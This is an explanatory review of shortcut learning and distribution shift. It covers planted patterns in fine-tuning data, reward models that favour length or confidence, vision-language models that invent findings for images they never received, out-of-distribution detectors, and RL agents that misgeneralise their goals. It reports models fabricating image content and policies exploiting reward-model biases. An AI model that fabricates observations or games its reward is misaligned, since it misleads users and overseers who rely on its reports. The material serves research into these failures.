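They planted a spurious pattern in either 10% or 90% of the training data. In some datasets, the good answers contained an unneeded word or date that the bad ones lacked. Other datasets covered only a narrow part of the task, such as sums whose answers lay between 1 and 5, or questions about a document where the good answer was always "no answer". They trained 162 models, one for each combination of three Llama models (3, 8 and 70 billion parameters), nine datasets, three methods and two proportions. The table shows average accuracy on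 a broader test, first at 10% and then at 90%.

| Task and planted pattern | SFT | DPO | KTO |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sums, extra word | 55% → 57% | 78% → 78% | 80% → 81% |
| Sums, answers 1 to 5 | 54% → 64% | 79% → 78% | 80% → 75% |
| Document, extra word | 47% → 47% | 31% → 31% | 31% → 31% |
| Document, extra date | 40% → 42% | 31% → 30% | 30% → 32% |
| Document, answer late in text | 44% → 32% | 31% → 30% | 30% → 29% |
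| Document, always "no answer" | 47% → 11% | 31% → 28% | 31% → 20% |

Shuieh and colleagues conclude that DPO and KTO are relatively robust on sums and that SFT does better on documents. This holds for the overall scores, but most of those differences are already present at 10%, so they may have little to do with the planted patterns. From 10% to 90%, by contrast, SFT lost 36 and 12 points on the last two document patterns, while DPO lost 3 or less.

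The extra words and dates had almost no effect with any method. One likely reason is that these cues are in the output. A cow classifier that relies on grass gets a cow on sand wrong, whereas a language model that has learned to put "the" or a date into every answer can still answer correctly. "No answer" is harmful because it replaces the answer. (On two further tasks, which asked for text under odd constraints, nearly all the models scored close to zero, so those tasks cannot separate the methods.)

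### Reward models that score length and style

An unneeded date matters more if a model earns points for it. In reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), people compare pairs of answers, a reward model learns to predict their choices, and the language model then trains to get high scores from the reward model. *Debiasing Reward Models via Causally Motivated Inference-Time Intervention* (2026) describes the usual formulation. If r(q, y) is the score for answer y to query q, the probability that people prefer y₁ to y₂ is

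P(y₁ preferred to y₂) = σ(r(q, y₁) − r(q, y₂)), where σ(z) = 1/(1 + e⁻ᶻ)

The training loss is the negative logarithm of this probability, which is the logistic loss with the difference in scores as the margin. The reward model can lower this loss by using any property that correlates with people's choices. Suppose people pick the longer of two equally good answers 65% of the time. The best-fitting reward model then scores the longer answer higher by ln(0.65/0.35), or about 0.62. This predicts the comparisons well, but a language model optimised against the reward model can gain the same advantage by padding its answers. It can then write answers longer than any that people compared, so the optimisation itself causes a distribution shift.

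Besides length, the same paper lists paragraph breaks, exclamation marks and bold type as cues. The way developers collect pairs can make these cues very easy to use. *Exploring the Limits of the Delta Learning Hypothesis* (2026) examined pairs for DPO in which one model wrote the better answer and another wrote the worse one. For some pairs of models, length alone was "a trivial shortcut" to telling the answers apart, and for others a simple linear classifier could distinguish them by formatting.

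Fein, Lamparth and colleagues (2026), in *One Bias After Another*, measured the effect of answer length on five reward models, four of them at or near the state of the art. For each school maths problem in a set, they had a wrong answer of about 184 words, a correct answer of about 171 words, and a version of the correct answer padded to about 477 words. A reward model that scores answers only on correctness should score the padded answer above the wrong one as often as it does the short correct answer.

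Of the five models that Fein and colleagues tested, an older one based on DeBERTa showed the familiar bias toward longer answers. It did no better than chance when the answers had similar lengths, but it usually chose the correct answer when that answer was padded. Several newer models had the opposite bias and sometimes chose a shorter wrong answer over a padded correct one. Their developers had selected training data to remove the bias toward length, and Fein and colleagues think this may have overcorrected. When the correct answer began with an expression of uncertainty, the five models' accuracy at choosing it fell by 22.6% on average, and all five were affected.

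Penalising length during RLHF can shift the problem to another cue. In *Reward Bias Substitution*, Lamparth, Fein and colleagues (2026) trained a 3-billion-parameter Llama model against one of those newer reward models, and in some runs subtracted points for every 100 tokens (word pieces) in an answer. The penalty shortened the answers, but it also made the model express more confidence and answer fewer open factual questions correctly. Its multiple-choice score did not change. In runs without the penalty, confidence and accuracy stayed the same as before training.

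Lamparth and colleagues attribute this to optimisation moving from length to confidence, which the reward model also favours. It may also happen because caveats take up words, so a model trained to be brief drops them. Either way, checking the original answer pairs can miss the problem, because it appears only in the answers the newly trained model writes. Lamparth and colleagues reviewed 30 published works on correcting such biases and found none that reported enough evidence to rule out this kind of substitution.

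### Answers without the picture

Vision-language models answer questions about pictures, and the wording of a question can itself predict the answer. In *Mirage*, Asadi, O'Sullivan and colleagues (2026) asked such models 200 questions about pictures without supplying the pictures. When asked for the number on a licence plate, Gemini-3-Pro gave one and added that the plate was from Texas. GPT-5 judged the answers, and an answer counted as a "mirage" if it neither mentioned the missing picture nor expressed uncertainty. According to Live Science's *AI 'mirages' mean tools used to analyze medical scans could fabricate their findings*, all 12 models tested produced mirages to some degree. The frontier models, which included versions of GPT-5, Gemini 3 and Claude Opus 4.5, did so over 60% of the time on average. A common instruction to base statements on the visual evidence raised the rate to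 90–100% for most models.

The researchers asked Gemini-3-Pro to diagnose scans, heart traces and skin photographs without supplying any images, repeating the request 200 times for each kind. The model invented findings, and it reported diseases far more often than normal results. The prompt for this test claimed that one image was attached, which makes the error more understandable, but a failed upload could produce the same situation in practice.

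Four of the models were also tested on six established benchmarks with and without the pictures. Without pictures, they kept 70–80% of their accuracy on average. The paper gives full counts for three models on three of the benchmarks, which cover university subjects (MMMU-Pro), medicine (MedXpertQA-MM) and microscopy (MicroVQA). The table shows accuracy with pictures first, then without.

| Model | MMMU-Pro | MedXpertQA-MM | MicroVQA |
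|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.1 | 76% → 48% | 66% → 44% | 62% → 44% |
| Gemini-2.5-Pro | 68% → 50% | 66% → 49% | 64% → 45% |
| Gemini-3-Pro | 81% → 45% | 78% → 38% | 69% → 32% |

Some of the accuracy that remains without pictures comes from lucky guesses. GPT-5.1 kept 71% of its raw accuracy on MicroVQA, but if every question has five options, guessing gives 20%, and the model kept only 57% of its accuracy above that level. Asadi and colleagues' counts for Gemini-3-Pro in medicine and microscopy do not support their claim that every model scored more without pictures than it gained from having them. On all three benchmarks, Gemini-3-Pro gained about twice as much from the pictures as its predecessor did, so it depended less on the text.

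Much of the information needed to answer a question about an image can be in the question's text. The researchers fine-tuned a text-only model with 3 billion parameters on 100,000 questions about chest X-rays, without the X-rays. On unseen questions from the same benchmark, it beat the frontier models, and it beat radiologists by more than 10% on average. Training on that benchmark's own questions gave it an advantage, but it could only have used patterns in the text.

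A good score without the picture does not prove that a model ignores the picture when it has one, and Asadi and colleagues do not claim this. For a test that gives more direct evidence, they removed every question that any of the three models in the table had answered correctly without the picture, leaving 23% of MicroVQA. On these questions GPT-5.1 scored 15.4% with the pictures, below the 20% expected from guessing. Many of these questions have wording that points to a wrong answer, so we would expect a model that still follows the wording when it can see the picture to score below chance. The remaining questions may also just be harder.

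### Why training permits it, and newer models

Ahmed, Miah and colleagues (2026), in *Teaching Vision-Language Models to Decline*, give two reasons why ordinary training allows this behaviour. Let Q be the question, V the picture and A the answer. The lowest average loss for a model that ignores the picture exceeds the lowest loss for any model by

H(A | Q) − H(A | Q, V) = I(A; V | Q)

Here H measures the uncertainty that remains about the answer, and I is the information the picture adds once the question is known. For a yes-or-no question that the picture always settles, ignoring the picture raises the average loss by 0.69 if the wording gives no hint of the answer, by 0.33 if the wording alone makes "yes" 90% likely, and by 0.06 if it makes "yes" 99% likely. The more predictable the answers are from the wording, the less a model can lower its training loss by using the picture.

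The other reason is that the picture is never missing or mismatched in the training data, so the loss does not constrain what the model does in those cases, just as it did not constrain the first network's output for a star in the top left. Ahmed and colleagues suggest that the model answers as if it had been given the kind of picture that usually accompanies such a question.

Their experiments support the second reason better. They trained ten open models on questions paired with the right picture, a blank picture or one of two kinds of wrong picture. In the last three cases, the target response was to decline to answer. The mirage rate on blank or wrong pictures fell from 45–88% to 3–18%. A loss term that rewarded the model for using the picture, which addresses the first reason, left the rate near its original level in a diagnostic run. Training models to decline also made them decline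 some questions paired with the right picture. In four runs of one model, this happened for 3.5–25% of such pictures.

The same paper includes a test of five commercial models without pictures, among them GPT-5.5, Claude Sonnet 4.6 and Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite, all released in 2026. For 46.1% of the questions, at least one of the five models answered correctly. This figure combines the results of all five models, and some of the correct answers will be luck because each question had five attempts. The benefit of having the picture ranged from 1 to 77 percentage points across the ten subject areas, so in some areas a benchmark score still provides almost no information about vision. The 46.1% figure counts only correct answers and does not show how often these models describe a picture they never received.

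There is less evidence on current models for the other cues. The length and hedging biases persisted in leading reward models of early 2026, although the length bias had often reversed direction. The HANS results come from 2019 models, and the template results stop at GPT-4o and Llama 4, so neither shows whether the frontier models of 2026 still make those mistakes.

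## What a network outputs on inputs far from its training data

Training does not determine a network's output on inputs very different from its training data, but the output still depends on the network's weights and is fairly predictable for some kinds of unfamiliar input. If a photograph is so noisy that hardly any learned features respond to it, a network tends to give something like an average answer. If a measurement is ten times larger than any in the training data, many networks extrapolate in a straight line. If a familiar shortcut feature appears in an input with a different correct answer than usual, such as sand behind a cow, a network can be confidently wrong.

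### When no learned feature responds

Suppose 70% of a classifier's training examples belong to class A, 20% to B and 10% to C. A model that ignored its input would give the same probabilities every time, and its average loss would be lowest if those probabilities matched the class shares:

−0.7·ln 0.7 − 0.2·ln 0.2 − 0.1·ln 0.1 ≈ 0.80 nats

(A nat is the unit of this loss when the logarithm is natural.) Giving each class a third would cost 1.10 nats, and giving A 98% and the others 1% each would cost 1.40. The best single output of this kind is the optimal constant solution. For any loss ℓ and training answers yᵢ, it is

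f* = the constant f that minimises (1/N) Σᵢ ℓ(f, yᵢ)

With squared error, f* is the average training answer. For networks that predict a normal distribution instead of a single number, f* is the average and spread of the training answers.

Kang, Setlur and colleagues (2023), in *Deep Neural Networks Tend To Extrapolate Predictably*, found that outputs drift towards this constant as inputs become less like the training data. They trained convolutional networks on seven image datasets and a small language model on Amazon reviews. The unfamiliar test data included sketches of ImageNet objects, blurred faces, and skin images from patients in other countries. They scored how unfamiliar each test set was by how well a separate classifier could tell it from the training data. The higher the score, the closer the outputs were to the constant, under three different losses.

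Networks that predicted a normal distribution gave a wider spread on more unfamiliar inputs. This helps rule out the simpler explanation that all outputs shrink towards zero, which would make a classifier less confident but would not widen a predicted spread. The result for Amazon reviews is weaker evidence because the researchers strengthened the shift by keeping only the reviews that the model had misclassified. Models tend to be less confident about their mistakes, so this selection alone would bring the outputs closer to the constant.

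They attribute this behaviour to a weaker signal inside the network. A layer multiplies its input φ by a matrix of weights W, adds a constant vector b (the bias) and applies a nonlinear function. After training, W responds strongly to only a few directions, mostly those in which φ points for training examples. For an unfamiliar input, more of φ lies outside those directions, so Wφ is smaller, and the loss of signal builds up from layer to layer. If each layer passed on 70% of the usual signal, only 17% would remain after five layers. The biases, which are the same for every input, then determine most of the output. When Kang and colleagues set the signal at a late layer to zero, the output was close to the optimal constant solution.

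The paper only partly explains why the biases encode that constant. It proves that, in a simplified network, the final bias is proportional to the sum of the labels (+1 or −1) of the training examples with the smallest margin. This bias therefore matches the class shares only if those few examples have about the same mix of classes as the whole training set.

The drift can also stop well short of the constant. Hein, Andriushchenko and Bitterwolf (2018), in *Why ReLU networks yield high-confidence predictions far away from the training data*, measured the average probability that classifiers gave to their top class. For the classifier trained on handwritten digits, it fell from 99.1% on ordinary test images to 46.3% on blurred noise. For the one trained on CIFAR-10 photographs, it fell only from 94.9% to 82.5%, although the constant solution for ten equally common classes would give each class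 10%.

### When an input is scaled up

A network of ReLU units divides the space of inputs into a finite number of regions and computes a linear function (plus a constant) in each. Beyond the outermost breakpoint, the function is a straight line. Suppose such a network learns x² from examples between −1 and 1. The slope of x² at 1 is 2, so a network that fits closely up to the edge continues roughly as 2x − 1. It gives 5 instead of 9 at x = 3, and 19 instead of 100 at x = 10. The error is (x − 1)², which grows without limit.

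Xu, Zhang and colleagues (2020), in *How Neural Networks Extrapolate*, proved that the output of very wide two-layer ReLU networks trained on squared error approaches a straight line along any direction from the origin. In their experiments with ordinary networks, the output became linear almost immediately outside the training range, where a straight line explained more than 99% of its variance. When the true function was also linear, the networks extrapolated well, provided that the training examples covered every direction from the origin. The researchers note that a spurious correlation can break this condition, since a training set that shows camels only in deserts lacks some combinations of features.

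Networks with other activation functions continue differently. In *Exactness at Inference*, Rocha, Dutra and colleagues (2026) trained three small networks to compute x² on inputs between −3 and 3. The network with sigmoid units levelled off at about 20 on one side and 23 on the other, because a sigmoid unit's output is bounded. Another used GELU, a smoothed version of ReLU that is common in transformers. A single GELU unit flattens out on one side, but the GELU network grew in both directions because some of its units flattened out on the left and others on the right. At x = 200 it gave about 1,100 instead of 40,000.

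In a classifier, the straight lines are the scores of the classes, and the softmax function turns scores into probabilities. For two classes whose scores differ by z, the top class gets probability 1/(1 + e⁻ᶻ). Suppose that the difference grows in step with the factor α by which we multiply the input, and equals 1 at α = 1:

| Scaling factor α | Probability of the top class |
|---|---|
| 1 | 73% |
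| 2 | 88% |
| 5 | 99.3% |
| 10 | 99.995% |

Hein and colleagues proved that, under a mild condition on the weights, the top probability of a ReLU classifier tends to 1 as the input is scaled up in almost any direction. They also multiplied images of random noise by increasing factors until their classifiers were 99.9% confident. The median factor was 1.5 for the digit classifier, 8.1 for the CIFAR-10 classifier and 28.1 for the classifier of house-number photographs.

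Real images cannot grow like this because their pixel values have a maximum. But the classifiers still gave more than 95% confidence to almost all of the scaled noise after it was moved back into the permitted range. Training the networks to be unsure about noise, including noise altered to raise their confidence, reduced the problem without making them less accurate. Larger inputs could still produce near-certainty, though on CIFAR-10 the training raised the median scaling factor required to 45.3.

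### Which networks diverge and which settle on a constant

Rocha and colleagues attribute the conflict between these results to differences in architecture. They expect outputs to diverge in networks that predict an unbounded number from a few inputs and have no normalisation layers, which keep internal signals at a standard size. They expect networks with softmax outputs, normalisation or high-dimensional inputs to settle on a constant output.

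This division is useful for regression but incomplete for classifiers. A softmax keeps probabilities between 0 and 1, but it does not keep them near the class shares. Hein and colleagues drove classifiers with softmax outputs and high-dimensional inputs to near-certainty. The same classifier can output probabilities near the class shares for some inputs and near-certainty for others, because an unfamiliar direction weakens the internal signal and a larger input strengthens it. In a ReLU network without biases, multiplying the input by α multiplies every score by α, so an input six times as large would restore a signal that had fallen to 17%.

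The effect of a larger input also depends on the type of normalisation. Layer normalisation rescales the signal separately for each input, which removes most of the effect. After training, batch normalisation uses averages fixed during training, so it does not limit the effect in this way.

Rocha and colleagues also argue that settling on a constant is in some respects more dangerous than diverging, because a plausible mid-range value raises less suspicion. They do not measure this, but the example of x² between −1 and 1 supports the claim. At x = 3, a network that had settled on 1/3, the average of the training answers, would be off by 8.67, while the straight line is off by only 4. Checking that outputs stay between 0 and 1, as all the training answers did, would catch the line's answer of 5 but not the constant.

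Far from the training data, a classifier with balanced classes is usually more dangerous if its outputs diverge than if they settle to a constant. With ten equally common classes, the constant output gives each class 10%, which anyone who looks at the probabilities can recognise as uncertainty. A diverging classifier gives one class close to 100%, just as it does on familiar images. The constant output is dangerous when one class dominates. If 1% of the patients in a training set have a disease, the constant output is "healthy" with 99% confidence.

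The harm also depends on what the system does with its output. Kang and colleagues tested this with a task that gave a reward of +1 for naming the right class, −4 for naming a wrong one and 0 for abstaining. One network learned to predict the reward of each option. With ten equally common classes, its constant solution is the average reward of each option, which is 0.1 − 4 × 0.9 = −3.5 for every class and 0 for abstaining. Its predictions moved toward these values as images became less familiar, so it abstained more often. An ordinary classifier, for which abstaining was never the right answer in training, almost never abstained. The two did about equally well on familiar images, but the reward predictor's advantage grew with the shift.

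This abstention is not guaranteed either. If one class makes up a share p of the training data, the average reward for always naming it is p − 4(1 − p), which is positive when p exceeds 80%. A reward predictor that reverted to these constant averages would then name the common class instead of abstaining.

### When the shortcut is present and the answer has changed

Kang and colleagues found two clear exceptions to the drift. Adversarial changes to images of digits moved the outputs away from the constant and made the internal signals larger. Scattered noise pixels had the same effects on a network that estimated people's ages from their faces. That network predicted higher ages as the noise increased, and the researchers suspect it had learned to treat uneven texture as a sign of wrinkles. If so, the noisy faces activated a feature the network had learned, even though they were unlike its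 training data.

The cow on sand is a simpler case. The score of −8 that it got from the classifier with weights (1, 9) is a probability of 99.97% for "camel". Each cue has a familiar value, so the signal does not weaken. Only the combination is new. (A trained agent can likewise go on acting competently towards the wrong goal.)

An input can also contain the shortcut feature but none of the classes the network knows. Ming, Yin and Li (2021) trained networks on Waterbirds and tested them on landscapes with no birds in *On the Impact of Spurious Correlation for Out-of-distribution Detection*. On average, the networks classified 93.9% of the water scenes as waterbirds and 80.7% of the land scenes as landbirds. Another network was trained to tell grey hair from other hair on photographs where most grey-haired people were men. It classified 86.5% of bald men as grey-haired.

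### How detectors score novelty

Out-of-distribution detection tries to catch unfamiliar inputs before anyone acts on the output. A detector computes a score S(x) for each input and rejects the input if S(x) falls below a threshold, which developers often set so that 95% of familiar inputs pass. Most detectors use a network that has already been trained, in one of two ways:

- Confidence: the maximum softmax probability, S(x) = maxₖ p(k | x), is the probability of the top class.
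- Distance: the Mahalanobis score compares the network's internal features h(x) with the average features μₖ of each class. It is S(x) = −minₖ (h(x) − μₖ)ᵀ Σ⁻¹ (h(x) − μₖ), where Σ describes how the features vary within classes. A nearest-neighbour detector measures the distance to the closest training examples instead.

The next table applies these scores to the three kinds of unfamiliar input. The distance entries in the first two rows follow from how the score works, not from a particular experiment.

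| Unfamiliar input | Internal signal | Typical output | Confidence score | Distance score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Activates no learned feature | weak | near the optimal constant solution | flags it, unless one class dominates | usually flags it |
| Scaled far up | very strong | a straight line, or near-certainty | misses it | usually flags it |
| Contains a misleading shortcut | normal | the shortcut's class, with confidence | misses it | often misses it |

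Li, Lu and colleagues (2025) argue in *Out-of-Distribution Detection Methods Answer the Wrong Questions* that neither type of score measures whether an input comes from a new distribution. A cat–dog classifier should be unsure about a blurred animal that could be either, even though such an image is familiar to it. It may also be confident about a picture of an aeroplane, which is new to it, if the picture contains a feature that separates cats from dogs.

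Distance-based detection fails when the network has not learned features that distinguish the new inputs from its training data. Li and colleagues trained a network to recognise aeroplanes, cats and trucks, then used the Mahalanobis score to detect dogs. The AUC was 0.537, barely above chance, because telling cats from trucks does not require any feature that separates cats from dogs. They also trained linear classifiers to separate the features of familiar inputs from those of new ones, which a real detector could not do because it has no examples of the new inputs. Even these classifiers could not fully separate the harder sets, so a better distance formula would not be enough.

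Distance from the training data is also an imperfect guide to whether a network can answer. Rocha and colleagues trained networks on the function sin(x² + y²) and tested them farther out. Because the function repeats, someone who knew the formula could work out 56.3% of the test answers from values inside the training range. Those test points were on average farther from the training data than the rest, so a distance detector rejected them more readily. Comparing the outputs of six networks did not help much either. Their error was above 4, although the true function stays between −1 and 1, and they disagreed with each other by less than a quarter of that error. Networks that continue in straight lines beyond their training data can all be wrong in the same direction.

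### Detection when shortcuts are present

Ming and colleagues varied how often the background matched the bird in training, from 50% (no correlation) to 90%. The table shows the share of new pictures that a detector accepted as familiar with its threshold set to accept 95% of the familiar ones. The detector used the energy score, which combines the scores of all classes.

| Background matches bird in training | 50% | 70% | 90% |
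|---|---|---|---|
| Landscapes without birds | 60% | 74% | 74% |
| Three unrelated image collections, average | 19% | 37% | 51% |

The detector missed more pictures as the correlation grew, but the correlation explains only some of the landscapes it missed. It missed 60% of landscapes even when the background did not predict the bird, presumably because they looked so much like the training backgrounds. The rise from 60% to 74% is also only slightly larger than the standard deviation between training runs, about 12 points. The rise for the unrelated collections is much larger.

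Zohrabi, Hasani and colleagues (2025), in *Spurious-Aware Prototype Refinement for Reliable Out-of-Distribution Detection*, compared twelve detectors, including their own, SPROD, on five datasets in which images from outside the training distribution share shortcuts with images from inside it. SPROD needs no background labels. It averages the features of each class, uses the averages to classify the training images, and gives the misclassified images separate averages, on the assumption that many of them have unusual backgrounds. It then reassigns images to the nearest average for their class, recalculates the averages, and scores a new image by its distance to the closest one. The table gives the AUC as a percentage, where 50 is chance.

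| Detector | Waterbirds | CelebA | UrbanCars | Animals MetaCoCo | Spurious ImageNet | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Maximum softmax | 62.3 | 46.0 | 38.5 | 79.7 | 83.1 | 61.9 |
| Mahalanobis | 90.2 | 57.8 | 91.8 | 62.9 | 58.4 | 72.2 |
| Nearest neighbours | 98.6 | 54.5 | 91.1 | 79.7 | 77.4 | 80.3 |
| SPROD | 98.8 | 61.6 | 97.4 | 82.1 | 85.3 | 85.0 |

On CelebA and UrbanCars, the maximum softmax score did worse than chance, meaning it tended to be higher for new pictures than for pictures of the known classes. This can happen when a classifier assigns high confidence to any picture with the shortcut and low confidence to known objects without it. Distance-based scores did much better on the datasets with two classes, but the Mahalanobis score lost this advantage on the two datasets with many classes.

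The average also doesn't show how many new pictures even the best detector, SPROD, misses. At the threshold that accepts 95% of familiar pictures, SPROD accepted 49.1% of the new ones on average. It accepted 4.7% on Waterbirds and 93.7% on CelebA, where the new pictures were of bald men.

SPROD's near-perfect AUC on Waterbirds came from a comparison in which the detectors used features from a pretrained network that had not been fine-tuned on the birds. Such features can preserve distinctions that the bird task does not need, so the result does not necessarily contradict Li and colleagues. When Zohrabi and colleagues fine-tuned the network on Waterbirds, detection generally got worse, especially for distance-based methods, as one would expect from Li and colleagues' argument.

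These benchmarks test whether a detector flags classes the network has never learned. A waterbird on land counts as familiar because the training set contains a few. A perfect detector would therefore accept the picture, and the classifier could still label it a landbird.

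## Trained agents that pursue the wrong target

In reinforcement learning, a program called an agent acts in an environment, such as a video game, and receives a numerical reward that depends on what happens there. Training adjusts the agent's policy, the rule that maps what it observes to what it does, so that it collects more reward.

An agent can learn the wrong goal even when the reward matches exactly what the designers want. Suppose a game gives 10 points for touching a coin, and the coin always lies at the right-hand end of the level. An agent that heads for the coin gets the same reward as one that simply heads right, just as shape and background fitted the training pictures equally well in the second cow example. If the coin moves, the agent that heads right will still jump over every obstacle but run past the coin. This is called goal misgeneralisation, where an agent keeps its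 skills on unfamiliar inputs but pursues a goal other than the intended one. *Superintelligent Agents Pose Catastrophic Risks* (Bengio, Cohen and colleagues, 2025) distinguishes it from goal misspecification, where the reward itself fails to capture what the designers want.

### Goals that earn the same reward

Friedl, Ward and colleagues (2026), in *The Impossibility of Eliciting Latent Knowledge*, study how to train an AI system to report its beliefs honestly, including beliefs about things its developers cannot observe. For this they define goal-environment ambiguity. Let S be the set of conditions that occur in training, U the reward the developers use, and Ũ some other reward. The training environment is ambiguous between U and Ũ if

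for every condition σ in S: {policies that maximise U under σ} = {policies that maximise Ũ under σ}

Ambiguity does harm only if the two rewards also diverge, meaning that under some other condition every policy that is best for Ũ does very badly on U. Friedl and colleagues prove that if there is both ambiguity and divergence, and the training method may return any agent that is fully capable under S, then it may return one that pursues Ũ under new conditions.

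This result follows almost directly from the definitions. It shows that training behaviour alone cannot guarantee that an agent has the right goal. It does not show how often agents learn the wrong one, because real training methods have inductive biases that make some capable agents more likely than others.

One of their examples is a model that learns to judge whether code is correct from an engineer's labels. Even if every label is right, the model earns the same reward for saying whether the code is correct as for saying what the engineer would say. The two answers differ when the code has bugs too subtle for the engineer to find. If the engineer also makes predictable mistakes during training, imitating the engineer earns more reward, and Friedl and colleagues prove that every fully capable agent then imitates the engineer. This situation resembles the first cow example, where the best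 rule for the training data was the wrong one.

The definition is strict enough that the game stops being ambiguous if the coin lies somewhere else in 1% of training levels. An agent that always heads right would still lose at most about 1% of the reward. Whether such a small difference changes what an agent learns is an empirical question.

### Coins, cheese and keys

In *Goal Misgeneralization in Deep Reinforcement Learning*, Langosco, Koch and colleagues (2021) ran the coin experiment with CoinRun, a game that generates a new level for every attempt. The agent starts on the left, sees only the screen's pixels, and has to get past enemies and obstacles. During training, the coin was always at the right-hand end of the level. When the coin was placed elsewhere after training, the agent generally ignored it and went on to the end.

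The researchers then trained further agents with the coin placed at random in a small share of levels. A share of 2% was enough to greatly reduce the failure, and larger shares reduced it further. A few exceptions can therefore do a lot when the agent cannot memorise them, as the Waterbirds network did. (That contrast is only suggestive, since the tasks differ in much else.)

Even without random placement, agents missed the coin slightly less often than an agent that could not see it would have. The coin may not have attracted them, however. *CoinRun: Solving Goal Misgeneralisation* (2023) says that a small surplus in its own agent's results plausibly came only from skill at avoiding monsters, lava and dead ends. The same paper reports that a second agent behaved correctly when it kept learning in the test levels without any reward information there. Such levels can show that the coin and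 the end of the level are separate, but not which one the reward was for, so something in the method must have determined which.

In another game from Langosco and colleagues, a mouse had to find a piece of cheese in a maze. When the cheese was always in the upper right corner during training, the mouse later went to that corner wherever the cheese was. The researchers then trained other agents with the cheese placed at random in increasingly large regions around the corner. Agents trained with larger regions did better, but they still used location as a cue unless the region was quite large, even though heading for the corner did not always work in training.

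The third game in Langosco and colleagues' study rewards the agent only for opening chests, and each chest uses up one key. In training there were twice as many chests as keys, so keys were scarce and collecting them was nearly always worthwhile. In the test there were twice as many keys as chests. The agent went out of its way to collect all the keys before opening the last chest, although half of them were useless. Sometimes it spent the rest of the episode trying to reach the keys shown in its inventory at the top of the screen. The researchers suggest that keys were the easier target to learn because the agent encounters them more often than rewards.

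### A guide that goes the wrong way

*Goal Misgeneralization* (Shah, Varma and colleagues, 2022) describes an agent that, unlike those in the games above, could have noticed its mistake, because its input included its past rewards. The agent moved through a simulated three-dimensional landscape and had to visit coloured spheres in an order that changed every time. It gained reward for each correct sphere and lost reward for each wrong one. During training it was sometimes accompanied by a scripted bot that visited the spheres in the right order, and it learned to follow the bot.

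When the researchers replaced the partner with one that visited the spheres in a bad order, the agent followed that one too. It was penalised repeatedly and scored far worse than an agent moving at random. Its input included the penalties, but its partners in training had never been wrong, so it had never had to use penalties to judge whether to follow a partner.

Shah and colleagues came across this case in an existing system. They designed many of their other examples to show the effect, and point out that such examples give little information about how often it occurs in practice.

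### Predicting preferences from training history

In *Understanding Goal Generalisation in Sequential Reinforcement Learning*, Brown and Young (2026) asked whether the target an agent will pursue can be predicted from its training. Their agents were convolutional networks with 4.8 million parameters that moved through mazes of 8 by 8 squares. Each maze contained an object of a fixed colour (black, red or blue) and shape (cross, plus, diamond or ring). Reaching the object earned a reward of +1 and ended the episode, and every other step earned −0.1.

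The researchers trained twelve agents on one object each. They then trained copies of these agents further with a red or black object as the target, which gave 96 more. (Blue would have duplicated red, since each occupies one colour channel of the image.) Another 190 agents had a distractor, an unrewarded second object, in the maze for at least part of their training. The researchers tested all 298 agents on pairs of objects. They added one new colour and two new shapes, which made 24 objects and 276 pairs. For each pair they ran 100 episodes and recorded how often the agent reached each object first and how often it reached neither within 200 steps.

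Training did not determine these choices, so the agents could have behaved erratically. To find out, Brown and Young gave each object a score for each agent and modelled the choice between objects A and B as a reward model does for two answers:

P(A rather than B) = σ(score of A − score of B), where σ(z) = 1/(1 + e⁻ᶻ)

This assumption is demanding because it means that an agent that picks A over B 80% of the time, and B over C 80% of the time, must pick A over C 94% of the time. The researchers fitted the scores on three quarters of the pairs and used them to predict the rest. In 89.73% of the held-out pairs, excluding near-ties, the scores correctly predicted which object the agent chose more often. By this measure, the preferences were largely coherent.

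Shape generally influenced the agents' choices more than colour did. Crosses had the strongest effect, and black, the colour of the maze walls, had the weakest. But whether shape or colour mattered more depended on the particular shape and colour. An agent trained on a red cross preferred crosses to red objects, while one trained on a red diamond preferred red objects to diamonds.

This may help explain an apparently opposite result from Langosco and colleagues. They trained an agent to reach a yellow diagonal line, then gave it a choice between a yellow gem and a red line. It chose the yellow gem in 89% of 102 cases. The two experiments used different networks and different drawings, so neither supports a general rule about shape and colour.

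Agents trained in two stages kept preferences from the first. An agent trained on blue diamonds and then on red crosses still strongly preferred blue things and diamonds. When the two targets shared a feature, the first stage also limited what the agent learned in the second. After training on red diamonds, training on red crosses strengthened the agent's preference for red, but its preference for crosses grew much less than in an agent trained on red crosses alone. Brown and Young compare this to gradient starvation, in which a feature that already lowers the loss slows the learning of others. Reversing the two stages could therefore change the final preferences considerably, though the researchers saw no strong effect of order when the targets shared no feature.

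### Latent policy gradients

To predict such preferences, Brown and Young simulate training on a small stand-in for the network. They call the method latent policy gradients, after the hidden ("latent") variables that represent what the agent has learned.

1. Describe each object by a list φ of ten zeros and ones, one for each of the four colours and six shapes. A red cross has a one for "red" and a one for "cross".
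2. Give the object a value v = φ · S w. Here w is a list of ten numbers that training will change, and S is a 10 × 10 table that determines how quickly each feature gains value and how far training on one feature spills over to another.
3. Turn values into choices. With objects a and b in the maze, the probabilities of reaching a, b or neither are proportional to e^v(a), e^v(b) and 1.
4. Simulate each training stage by changing w in small steps that raise the objective J = p + τ·h(p). In this formula p = σ(v) is the probability of reaching the target, and h(p) = −p ln p − (1 − p) ln(1 − p) measures how uncertain the outcome is. The second stage starts from the w that the first one produced.
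5. Compare the predicted choices with the real ones, and adjust S, τ and the starting value of w to reduce the difference. These are 57 numbers in total, shared by all 298 agents.

The term with τ stops the values from growing for ever. Without a distractor, each step changes w in proportion to

(1 − τv) · σ(v) · (1 − σ(v)) · Sᵀφ

so learning stops when the target's value reaches 1/τ. The fitted τ was 0.698, which puts this limit at 1.43 and the probability of reaching the target at 81%.

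A simplified case shows why early values persist and block later ones. All features are equally strong, there is no spillover, and every value starts at zero. Training on a red diamond raises its value to 1.43, split equally between "red" and "diamond". A red cross then already has a value of 0.72 because it is red, so the second stage adds only the other 0.72, again split equally between "red" and "cross".

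| Feature | After red diamond | After red diamond, then red cross | After red cross only |
|---|---|---|---|
| Red | 0.72 | 1.07 | 0.72 |
| Diamond | 0.72 | 0.72 | 0 |
| Cross | 0 | 0.36 | 0.72 |

"Diamond" keeps its value because the second stage never touches it, and "cross" ends up with half the value it would otherwise have had. Psychologists call the same effect in animals "blocking", and Brown and Young drew on a classic model of animal conditioning that predicts it.

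The fitted table S also reproduces the difference between crosses and diamonds. Starting from zero, training on a red cross would give "cross" about 67% of the object's value, while training on a red diamond would give "diamond" 44%.

Brown and Young measure the fit by the Kullback–Leibler divergence between predicted and observed choices, which is zero for a perfect prediction. The second column of figures comes from the harder test, because the method had been exposed only to agents with one training stage.

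| Method | All agents | Fitted on one-stage agents, tested on two-stage agents |
|---|---|---|
| Latent policy gradients | 0.151 | 0.185 |
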